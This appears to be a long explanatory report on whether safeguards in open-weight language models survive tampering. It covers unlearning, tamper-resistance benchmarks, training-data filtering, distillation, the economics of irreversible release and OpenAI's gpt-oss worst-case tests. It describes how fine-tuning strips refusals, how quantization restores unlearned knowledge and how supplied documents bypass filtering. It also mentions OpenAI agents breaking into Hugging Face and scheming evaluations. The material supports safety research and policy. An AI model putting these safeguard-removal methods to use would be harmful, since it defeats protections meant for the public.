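Nobody can directly calculate how much information remains in a large model's weights after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger ran an experiment. They collected facts that cannot be guessed from one another, such as the years of various twentieth-century events, and applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3, a language model with eight billion weights. They then trained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. This training could not teach the model the facts it left out, yet the model recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy on them, so most of the information had still been in the weights.

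The 88% recovery figure includes some lucky guesses. On questions with four choices, a model that has lost all the relevant knowledge still gets about 25% right by guessing. If the original model scored 60%, guessing alone would count as a 42% recovery, and an 88% recovery would mean a score of about 53%. Measured from the 25% baseline, the model would still have regained about 79% of what it had lost.

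Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned models on randomly generated birthdays and then tried to remove that information. Their results suggest that information learned through fine-tuning is easier to remove than information from the original training. Tests such as TOFU, which fine-tune a model on invented authors, may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is.

Researchers also found in 2024 that quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely, could restore knowledge that an unlearning method had apparently removed. This is probably because unlearning often changes the weights only slightly, and quantization can cancel small changes. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 5.0 to 4.8 and quantization rounds it to the nearest whole number, the weight is 5 again. Someone who compresses a model only to save money could therefore undo a safeguard without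 knowing it existed. Casper and colleagues list quantization, merging and distillation among the changes that can impair a model's safety, and note that researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant methods against deliberate use of these changes.

### Training a model to resist changes

In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates the harmful fine-tuning that others might do and adjusts the weights to make it less effective, while trying to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. Other defences use different training methods for the same purpose.

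Developers of such defences often report that their methods withstand further training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best have withstood only several hundred steps when other teams tested them. Developers probably test a defence against the attacks they had in mind when they designed it, but someone who downloads the model can try any attack.

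In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared models and defences by applying the same nine kinds of tampering to each of 21 open-weight models, five of which already had added defences. For each combination of model and tampering, they searched over many settings and kept the result that made the model most willing to answer harmful requests. They excluded results that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%, because a badly damaged model may agree to a harmful request without being able to help with it. In one case where they dropped this limit, a model's score on the test fell from 59% to 18%.

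Willingness is scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller and more convincing answers to harmful requests. The worst result for each of the 21 models was above 0.74. TAR, a prominent tamper-resistant training method, lowered the worst result by 0.12 compared with the same model without it. But even before any tampering, it also lowered the model's score on the general knowledge test from about 0.45 to 0.18. Most of this drop came from wrong answers, and some came from failing to answer in the requested format. Few people would choose a model that performed so much worse, so a developer would struggle to justify publishing it.

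Hossain and colleagues then ran their own tests of seven defences, including TAR, on three models. None reliably resisted the full range of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. They also tuned two defences for a much weaker attack, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. One defence then cut the harmfulness score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the stronger attack, the scores all stayed at 0.82 or above. Such defences may therefore help when a little harmful text gets into fine-tuning data by accident, but do little against a determined attacker.

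Most of these models had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, though shorter tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. The experiments also concerned refusal, and a model that refuses to answer may still hold all the relevant knowledge. The failures therefore do not directly show how long knowledge stays removed.

### Deep Ignorance

A developer can also leave the dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is nothing to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They filtered out biology text that could help with weapons as well as legitimate research. They measured success with questions on related but harmless topics to avoid working with dangerous information.

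Their filter has two stages:

1. Software searches every document for words from a list of specialist terms. It keeps a document with fewer than two of them, which applies to over 90% of documents.
2. A small language model reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges to be about the unwanted topics.

The small model used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that skips the second stage and removes every document the word search flags. It removed 8.42% of the documents from the main part of training and 9.36% from a shorter final part, where the two-stage filter removed only 4.96%. So the stricter filter discarded many harmless documents, but the models trained on filtered data did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

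Always picking the longest answer in the standard question set gives a score of 46%, while random guessing gives 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In another version of the test, which did not show the choices side by side, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles the model's internal representations of dangerous text. The two approaches suppressed the knowledge about equally well until the researchers trained the models further on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words and parts of words) of this training, over ten times more than the safeguards added after training could resist.

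In another experiment, the researchers trained the models further on encyclopaedia articles unrelated to the suppressed biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models did no better on that biology than before. This is perhaps the clearest evidence for filtering, because unrelated articles can bring back knowledge only if it is still in the weights.

The amount of training resisted is less impressive in absolute terms, since each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, or about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. Continuing for longer would cost little more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. They note that the harmless dataset and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to make, and suggest that truly dangerous material might be even harder to collect. That seems plausible,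 but they concede that nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. A user could get the same effect by connecting the model to a search engine. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the summaries, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of methods worked when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the summary. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the information for the model could also read it themselves. This limits the extra danger, though a model may still explain a difficult paper to someone who could not have understood it alone.

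The models were also weaker than other open models of their size, and the researchers tested them only with multiple-choice questions. Casper is an author of both *Deep Ignorance* and *TamperBench* and led the review of open problems, so it helps that other groups have also studied filtering.

### Other evidence on filtering

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data, so a document could lose a few medical phrases and keep the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. On medical text, the largest filtered model only matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the largest model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computation.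 The effect grew with model size under both methods, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models.

Rathi and Radford also measured how much further training on medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. Models trained with token filtering needed 13 times as much as models treated with an unlearning method that scrambles internal representations. Document filtering raised the requirement only 1.5 times over the same method, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. The two studies differed in subject matter, filters and model sizes, and Rathi and Radford counted an attack as successful only when the model had fully caught up. How well filtering withstands further training seems to depend heavily on how the developer does it.

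Rathi and Radford found that token filtering did not make models harder to train to refuse dangerous questions, even though a model that lacks the relevant knowledge might also fail to recognise such questions. After the same refusal training, the models with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not noticeably refuse more of the other questions. Models trained on filtered documents did worse, and refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

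Filtering has not always worked. Casper and colleagues cite one study in which it was ineffective on gpt-oss and another in which it failed for narrow scientific topics. It also seems to work badly for general tendencies such as rudeness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be rude without knowing anything in particular. If they are right, leaving the 2,200 rude replies out of the company's dataset would not reliably keep the model polite after someone else fine-tuned it.

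### Distilling a fresh model after unlearning

A developer that has already trained a model on unfiltered data can use the method in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025). The method first suppresses the unwanted capability with ordinary unlearning, then trains a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the first model's outputs. In the paper's experiments, the new model learned the behavior the first model still showed but mostly did not acquire the suppressed capability.

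They began with an experiment that explains why this might work. They trained one language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of the English-only model, on Korean text as well as English. The bilingual model appeared to have lost its Korean, but when they trained both models on Korean, it learned much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers and still differ greatly in how easily someone else can restore a capability.

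Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They calculate the damaged weights as

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ is the set of weights after unlearning and N is random noise. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. If a weight is 5, the noise is 2, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the damaged weight is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 2 = 2.12. The developer then trains the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. A higher α makes the removal last longer but the repair more expensive.

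At its strongest, this method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computation. It also required labels for only about 0.01% of the training data, while filtering requires a decision about every document. These results come from small models, and those in the language experiments had about 100 million weights. On Gemma 2, a model with two billion weights, the method made removed knowledge about biology and hacking harder to restore, but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average. Some other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired this model with too little data, only 0.015% of the amount used in its original training. A developer with more data might do better, but nobody has shown this for a model of the size that companies now publish.

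The method seems most attractive to a developer that already plans to distill a large model into a smaller, cheaper one, because adding an unlearning step first would cost little extra. The developer should then publish only the smaller model, since the large one still contains any knowledge that the unlearning step hid but did not remove.

### Why filtering has to come before training

Suppressed knowledge comes back easily because most of it is still in the weights. Further training only has to undo the small change that hides it, and undoing it for some facts also undoes it for others, as in Deeb and Roger's experiment. If the facts were filtered out of the training data, the model never learned them, and someone would have to find suitable text and teach it. That takes longer, and the text may be hard to obtain, but it is still possible, so filtering does not make a published model permanently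 safe.

But filtering the training data cannot remove a document's influence once the model has learned from it. A developer that decides only after training to publish its model must therefore pay for another full run on filtered data, try distillation, or accept a safeguard that others can probably undo. Casper and colleagues add that a developer may discover only at the end of a long run that its filter did not work. It would therefore be sensible to test the filter on a small model first, although a small model may be too weak to show what a large one would learn.

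A filter that removed too much is easier to correct than one that removed too little. If the developer later finds that its model lacks useful biology, it can train the model further on some of the missing documents or supply them in the prompt. But if the filter removed too little and the developer has published the model, the developer's later training can't change the copies that others hold. This is a reason to leave out documents that might be dangerous when training a model that might be published, provided that the loss to legitimate users is small.

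The developer also has to know in advance what to leave out. It can know this for weapons-related biology, and for a book if the author has already objected. Anna made her request after the company had trained its model, so the company could not have known to filter out her letters in particular. But it could have asked its customers for permission before training and left out the letters of everyone who did not give it.

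## How much more evidence should an irreversible release require?

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the chance to change its decision when it learns more. Economists have studied such losses since the 1970s, when they asked how to value natural land that could not be restored after development. Their work helps show how much testing is worth doing before an irreversible release, and when waiting is pointless.

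### The value of deciding later

The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) sets out the simplest version, in which a landowner can develop or preserve a tract of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, so an owner who builds in the first period has no choice left in the second. An owner who preserves the land can still build later, after learning what each use is worth.

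Analysts often replaced the uncertain benefits with their averages and picked the use with the higher one. Fisher admits to having done this himself. It ignores what the owner could gain by learning first, which economists call the option value (or quasi-option value):

option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

- D is the later benefit of developing the land, and P is the later benefit of preserving it.
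- E[…] is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.
- The first term is what an owner can expect who learns D and P and then picks the larger. The second is what an owner can expect who picks in advance, knowing only the averages.

The difference is never negative, because an owner can always ignore new information. The difference also does not depend on the owner disliking risk.

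In their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to a firm deciding whether to build a factory when the price of its product may soon rise or fall. The firm is much like someone with the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Building now gives up the chance to decide later, so the expected profit has to exceed the value of that chance.

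The option has value only if the future is uncertain and the step is irreversible. The OECD, in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis, adds that there must be an opportunity to learn more. Even then, the irreversible step may be the right one. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher treated irreversibility as something that lowers a project's benefits, never as a reason to forbid the project. The decision-maker then compares the reduced benefits with the costs as usual.

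### A worked example

Suppose a developer believes that its new model has a 10% chance of being harmful. Publishing the weights brings a gain of 100 if the model is safe and a loss of 500 if it is not, counting everyone affected. The developer can instead hold the weights for one period and test them, but the delay reduces the gain from a safe model to 90. The test is perfect, so the developer will never publish a harmful model after it. The average results are:

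- Publish now: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40
- Hold, test, and publish only if safe: 0.9 × 90 = 81

Publishing now is better than never publishing, so it would pass a simple cost-benefit test. But holding the release is about twice as good as publishing now.

Suppose the developer could recall every copy as soon as harm appeared, so that a harmful model caused a loss of 50 instead of 500. Publishing now would yield 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, which is more than 81. The model, the chance of harm and the test are the same as before, so irreversibility alone changes the best choice.

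On the same figures, if the developer could recall the model, it should skip the test and publish at once whenever the chance of harm is below about 17%. If it cannot recall the model, the chance has to be below about 2%. In this example, an irreversible release therefore needs enough evidence to make the chance of harm more than eight times lower.

The formula above gives an option value of 50. A developer that held the weights and learned nothing would get an average of 31 by publishing later (0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500), and the test raises this to 81. Fisher and Hanemann describe option value as a kind of tax on the irreversible step. A developer that ignores the chance to learn compares 40 from publishing now with 31 from publishing later, so it publishes now. With a tax of 50 on publishing now, it would compare −10 with 31 and hold the weights.

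Dixit and Pindyck instead measure how much the developer gains from being able to postpone the decision, which here is 81 − 40 = 41. Fisher argues that the two measures are formally equivalent, but in this example they differ by 9, because delay by itself loses 9. They agree only when waiting would be at least as good as acting even without news. Holding is better here by either measure.

Real tests make mistakes. If a test never raises a false alarm and catches a share c of harmful models, holding yields 81 − 50 × (1 − c). This exceeds 40 once c is above 0.18, so even a test that misses four out of five harmful models is worth waiting for. A test that catches every harmful model but wrongly stops half of the safe ones is also worth waiting for, though only barely.

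Testing can also go on too long. Suppose each round of testing reduces the gain by another 10 and catches half of the harmful models that earlier rounds missed. The average result is 56 after one round, 59.5 after two and 56.75 after three. The developer should stop testing after two rounds that find no harm, when the chance of harm has fallen from 10% to about 2.7%.

### What the example leaves out

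The figures count gains and losses to everyone, but the developer makes the decision and may bear little of the loss. Suppose it receives the whole gain from a safe model but bears only a tenth of the loss from a harmful one. Publishing now is then worth 85 to the developer and holding is worth 81, the same figures as for a model it could recall. It would publish at once, although holding is better overall. This is probably the best argument for having someone outside the company check the decision.

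The 10% is also a guess, since no one has a long record of how many similar models did serious harm. The size of the loss is even harder to estimate, and the decision depends heavily on it. If the loss were 5,000 instead of 500, publishing now would yield −410 on average. The developer should then publish only after a test that catches more than about 84% of harmful models.

A real model may be both useful and harmful, helping thousands of programmers and a few criminals. A test can only show what the model does, so someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable. The example also assumes that withheld weights stay private, but Stable Diffusion's leaked before its developer published them.

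The developer in the example can only publish or not publish. The theory is less clear when someone can choose how far to go, for example by developing only part of the land. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the argument for holding back in such cases applies more widely than economists had generally recognised. But the argument can fail if people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

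### Learning before publication and learning from it

In the example, the developer can learn whether the model is harmful without publishing it. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. In dependent learning, one can find out what one needs to know only by taking the irreversible step. An oil company, for example, may have to drill some exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, which strengthens the case for drilling a few. But botanists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann think that learning is independent in most environmental decisions.

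Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test whether the model helps with cyberattacks, or how easily further training removes its safeguards. It is harder to predict how many people will misuse the model or what useful things they will build with it, and some of this may become clear only after publication.

A developer cannot test a public release of model weights on a small scale, as an oil company can test a field by drilling one well, because one public copy can be copied any number of times. Hosted access is closer to an exploratory well because the developer can see how people use the model and still shut down the service. But it doesn't show what people would do with weights they could retrain.

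A developer can use what it learns after publishing a model to decide about the next one, but it learns this too late for the published one. Özcan and colleagues warn that, without testing before release, people may discover that a model crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it. They accept that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm before introducing safeguards could be a serious mistake. The concept of option value supports their argument, because evidence is most useful while someone can still act on it.

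Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, applies option theory to the timing of AI releases in general. In this model, a company can make cheap, easily reversible changes called patches, or more expensive and less reversible ones called pivots, such as a new base model. It does best to wait until its technical state reaches one of two thresholds, one for patching and one for pivoting. It also stops sharing information for short, publicly announced periods around the decision. The model predicts that companies will disclose fewer performance and safety results just before a major release. If that is right, outsiders get the least new information when they most want it. But the paper offers a theory and proposed tests, not evidence of how companies behave, and its pivots are new products rather than publications of weights.

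### Marginal risk

Defenders of open weights often reply that the loss of 500 in the example is too high, because some of the harm would happen without the release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes counting only the marginal risk, defined as how much open models increase intentional misuse beyond what closed models or existing technologies, such as web search, already allow. A model's explanation of how to do something dangerous matters much less if a search engine would have found the same explanation.

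Kapoor and colleagues examined research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, biological weapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that most of the studies did not clearly measure marginal risk. They concluded that researchers disagreed so much partly because their studies had examined different parts of the question. In some cases, such as the automated search for software vulnerabilities, experience with earlier technology suggested that the marginal risk was low.

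This is a strong argument against restricting a model merely because someone can imagine a misuse. It does not show that the marginal risk is generally low, since Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to tell. Their review dates from February 2024, and its judgement about vulnerabilities may no longer hold, given what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in 2026. The evidence has been slow to improve. Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that only one of 37 recent open-weight model families met all four of their proposed evaluation criteria.

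Marginal risk can reverse the result of the example. Suppose that, if the model is harmful, rivals would cause the same harm anyway with probability r. The loss caused by publishing then falls to 500 × (1 − r) on average, and publishing now yields

90 − 50 × (1 − r) = 40 + 50r.

Holding for the perfect test still yields 81, so publishing now is better once r is above 0.82.

This assumes that the rivals would reproduce the harm but not the benefits. If they would publish an equally good model, users would get most of the benefits anyway, and the gain of 100 would shrink too. Publishing now would yield 40 × (1 − r) and holding 81 × (1 − r), so holding would remain better however likely the rivals were to publish. A developer that discounts the harm because of its rivals should therefore also say how they affect the benefits. It may have good reason to discount the harm more than the benefits.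 For example, criminals might already have the tools they need, while speakers of a small language have no model that works well for them.

Small increases in risk can also accumulate over many releases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a frog that stays in slowly heating water. Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 1% a year, and each new open model raises it by a tenth of its current level. Every developer can truthfully describe its own contribution as small, but after 24 releases the chance is nearly 10%. No one can bring the risk back down by withdrawing the earlier models, so each release permanently raises the baseline for judging the next.

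The report proposes setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before comparing individual releases. With a limit of 3%, the twelfth release in this example would be the first to exceed it. That developer could fairly complain that it had added only a tenth to the risk, like everyone before it. A limit also has little effect if developers elsewhere ignore it, and it requires someone to estimate the total risk, which is harder than comparing two models.

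Total risk need not keep rising, since defences can improve too. Kapoor and colleagues expect marginal risk to change with society's defences as well as with the models. Tse and colleagues want the threshold for a release to depend on how well society could withstand the harm, so a model might be acceptable to publish one year but not another. They also advise developers to review periodically whether accumulated changes call for a different threshold.

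### The most optimistic judge decides

When several people can each take the same irreversible step, it can happen even if only the most optimistic of them favours it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles a problem at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

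Their example of an irreversible mistake is the release of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have released them. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical version, N judges each estimate the value of an action and take it if their estimate is above zero. Their errors are random and are as often too low as too high. If the action is in fact harmful and each judge has a probability p of mistakenly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them acts is

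P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each judge has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the value to be positive. Even if none of them is selfish or biased in favour of acting, the chance that someone acts is about 50% with four judges, 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

The unilateralist's curse is weaker for reversible actions because someone can undo the mistake, though Bostrom and colleagues note that this wastes effort and that the two sides may keep undoing each other's work. The curse applies most directly to model weights when several people hold the same file, such as partners or employees who could leak it. Developers with different models face different decisions, but if the models are similar enough, one developer's release gives the public roughly what the others had held back.

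When the curse is combined with the marginal-risk argument, each developer could use the mistakes it expects from others as a reason to take the same risk itself. If a model is harmful and ten rivals each have a 16% chance of mistakenly publishing one like it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 82%. In the earlier example, that is roughly the threshold above which a developer does better to publish at once.

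One remedy is for each judge to demand stronger evidence as the number of judges grows, because if nobody else has acted, the others have probably seen less favourable evidence. Bostrom and colleagues calculate thresholds for actions whose true values average zero and vary as much as the errors in the judges' estimates. A single judge should act on any estimate above zero, but with two judges each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to 1. The judges don't have to communicate and need only a rough idea of how many others could act.

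The people judging whether to release a model can also share their evidence, hold a vote or defer to an institution. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety, and the following February a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines. A national law can settle the matter within one country, but the country most optimistic about release then decides for the rest. A vote also requires deciding who takes part, since publication may affect millions of people who could not have published a model themselves.

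Requiring every reviewer to agree creates the opposite problem, because a company will then block many good releases along with the bad ones. If five reviewers make errors of the same size and each can veto a release whose true value is +1, there is a 58% chance that at least one will mistakenly block it.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice, because much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who acted when most of their contemporaries would have objected. They suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures. They add that earlier scholars may have deferred too much to authority, in which case a tendency to act alone would have helped to correct this. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up their concession and argues for the conclusion in its title.

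*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people wrongly apply the unilateralist's curse to every kind of agent. The original paper partly supports this, since judges who allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic can largely avoid the harm. Companies racing to publish first may not make that allowance.

### What delay can destroy

The example treats delay as a small loss of 10, but delay can also have permanent effects. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can run open-weight models on their own computers to look for vulnerabilities and respond to attacks. If criminals steal a hospital's records while a model that could have found the weakness is held back for testing, publishing the model later won't make the records private again.

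Keeping models closed can also do lasting harm to research. Kapoor and colleagues complain that developers regularly retire closed models, which prevents other scientists from repeating experiments that used them. Some studies, such as simulations of how people insult one another online, also need output that most closed models' safety filters would suppress.

Delay may also let one company's hosted model become so established that customers find it too expensive to leave. Kapoor and colleagues worry that if many products depend on the same model, they could all fail in the same way. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks on processors that put a great many computers at risk at once because their chips were similar. Businesses could still switch once an open alternative appeared, but like the team that adopted a feature-flag service, they might find that too much already depended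 on their first choice.

These benefits deserve the same scrutiny as the risks. The *International AI Safety Report* says it is unclear whether open-weight releases will increase or reduce competition overall. Özcan and colleagues cite a forecast that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but concede that few studies measure what open-weight models contribute. Kapoor and colleagues note that publishers of open models usually get less user feedback than companies that host theirs, which may make open models harder to improve.

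Delay would have to cause a large loss to change the result of the example. With a perfect test, publishing at once is better only if holding the model for one period loses more than about 56 of the 100. With a test that catches half of harmful models, the threshold is about 28. Delay might cause that much loss if defenders urgently needed the model to repair systems before attackers obtained similar tools. Such a loss is less likely for a chatbot that differs little from those already available.

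In this example, a delay is never worth it if the developer learns nothing from it. As Fisher points out, being able to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. If the developer holds the model for one period without testing it, the average result falls from 40 to 31. Running a test whose result the developer intends to ignore would be just as wasteful. Before delaying a release, the developer should therefore decide which test it is waiting for and what result would stop publication.

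## What is tested and decided before weights are published?

The tests a developer should wait for before releasing a model depend on whether it plans to host the model or publish the weights. A developer that hosts the model can test the whole service, including the filters that block dangerous requests and the staff who suspend accounts. Published weights don't come with these safeguards, so the developer has to test what a capable person could make the model do by modifying it.

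### Judging a service and judging a file

Suppose 1,000 people a month ask the letter-writing company's hosted model for fraudulent letters, and its refusals and filters stop 98% of them. Twenty succeed, and the company can ban them when it notices. If the company publishes the weights, one skilled person can train the model to stop refusing and upload the result, and the other 999 can download it.

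Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups of people who might misuse a published model: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. They consider the interaction between the groups more important than any single group, because ordinary users can run whatever a professional team shares. A safeguard that stops nearly everyone is therefore of little use once someone who can remove it publishes the altered model.

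Ordinary testing, in which someone sends the model questions and reads the replies, doesn't show how the model behaves after such changes. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, therefore recommends full-access audits, which let testers alter the weights. It considers these audits and careful selection of training data among the most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models, though it says future research could change this judgement. Tse and colleagues describe tests on altered models as giving an upper bound on what a model can do, which seems slightly too strong because another team might train the model better.

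The result also depends on which attacker the testers have in mind. A company with $1 million may be able to make a model dangerous even if a student with $1,000 cannot. Zhang wants developers to describe the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. He compares this to medical trials, where researchers commit to an analysis plan in advance. Without such a commitment, a developer could look at the results first and then choose an attacker whom the model doesn't help.

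### OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss

In July 2025, OpenAI was about to publish a language model's weights for the first time since GPT-2. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that chief executive Sam Altman postponed the launch a few days before it was due. He wanted more safety tests and another look at high-risk areas, and did not know how long this would take. Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, called the model phenomenal but added, "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI can deprecate, or retire, a hosted model whenever it likes.

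OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, in August. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests that contributed to the decision. The five researchers, all at OpenAI, played the role of an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, who could train an existing model much further but could not build one like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained one version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests, and others to be as capable as they could make them in biology or cybersecurity.

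The first version refused almost nothing and did about as well as before on general tests. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively to refuse harmful requests, so this result confirms that a publisher should rely little on refusals for protection against a capable attacker.

The researchers compared the other versions' scores with those of o3, a model OpenAI hosts, and three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. A version of gpt-oss that did no better than o3 was therefore probably below High too. The researchers tested the open-weight models to find out what gpt-oss would add to the models that anyone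 could already download.

In biology, the specially trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the most capable open-weight model, though often by a small margin. On a new test about what had gone wrong in unpublished laboratory procedures, both it and the original gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models. The specially trained model answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

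SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. On average, the specially trained versions did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include.

Training for cybersecurity achieved little. The model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker might manage that while searching a private copy of some software for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention. No model, including o3, succeeded in any of the five simulated computer networks without hints. They failed mostly because of general weaknesses,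 such as misjudging time limits or giving up too early. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so a developer could no longer assume that a leading model would be this limited.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, without significantly advancing it.

### How far the gpt-oss tests can be trusted

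Some of the study's shortcuts made gpt-oss look more dangerous, relative to other open-weight models, than it was. The researchers did not give the other models the same special training, so they compared the worst case for gpt-oss with a milder case for the others. The difference would probably have been smaller if all the models had received that training.

Other shortcuts may have led the researchers to underestimate the danger. They had fairly little specialist training data, gave the model only simple tools, and did not restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of their tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work, and some scores were uncertain by several percentage points.

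OpenAI used only about half of several biology datasets in training gpt-oss. Yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Wallace and colleagues take this to suggest that an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text. The result may equally mean that halving the data removes too little to affect performance.

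A published weights file stays the same, but methods for further training keep improving. OpenAI used its best methods of 2025, and somebody with the same file in 2030 may have better ones. This seems a good reason to leave a wide margin below any threshold.

The study supports the claim that gpt-oss added little to the risk from existing models more strongly than the claim that its total risk was low. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on the comparison with existing models, because a series of releases could reach dangerous levels of risk even if each release adds only a little.

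Thinking Machines, another American developer, reasoned in much the same way in 2026 about its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's internal tests, a study of versions trained not to refuse, and early access for four outside organisations. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI examined weapons and hacking risks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. None found a meaningful increase in risk over existing open-weight models. The company also asked whether Inkling's ability to work with images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. This is a sensible addition because two models with the same test score can differ a lot in how hard they are to use.

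The post gives no scores, so readers have to take its conclusions on trust. Thinking Machines concedes that it has not yet worked out what evidence it should require each time it widens access.

Better tests would not remove all doubt. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. In the same month, Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic hosts that model, so it can watch for such use and tighten its safeguards. A developer with the same doubt about a model it plans to publish has to resolve it before releasing the weights, or withhold them.

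### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

Tse and colleagues wrote their 2026 framework at Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. It applies only to open-weight models near the frontier of capability, and asks developers to consider four dimensions of risk:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model, under what rules and with what oversight.
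- **Threat source:** who or what could set off the harm, from criminals to honest mistakes.
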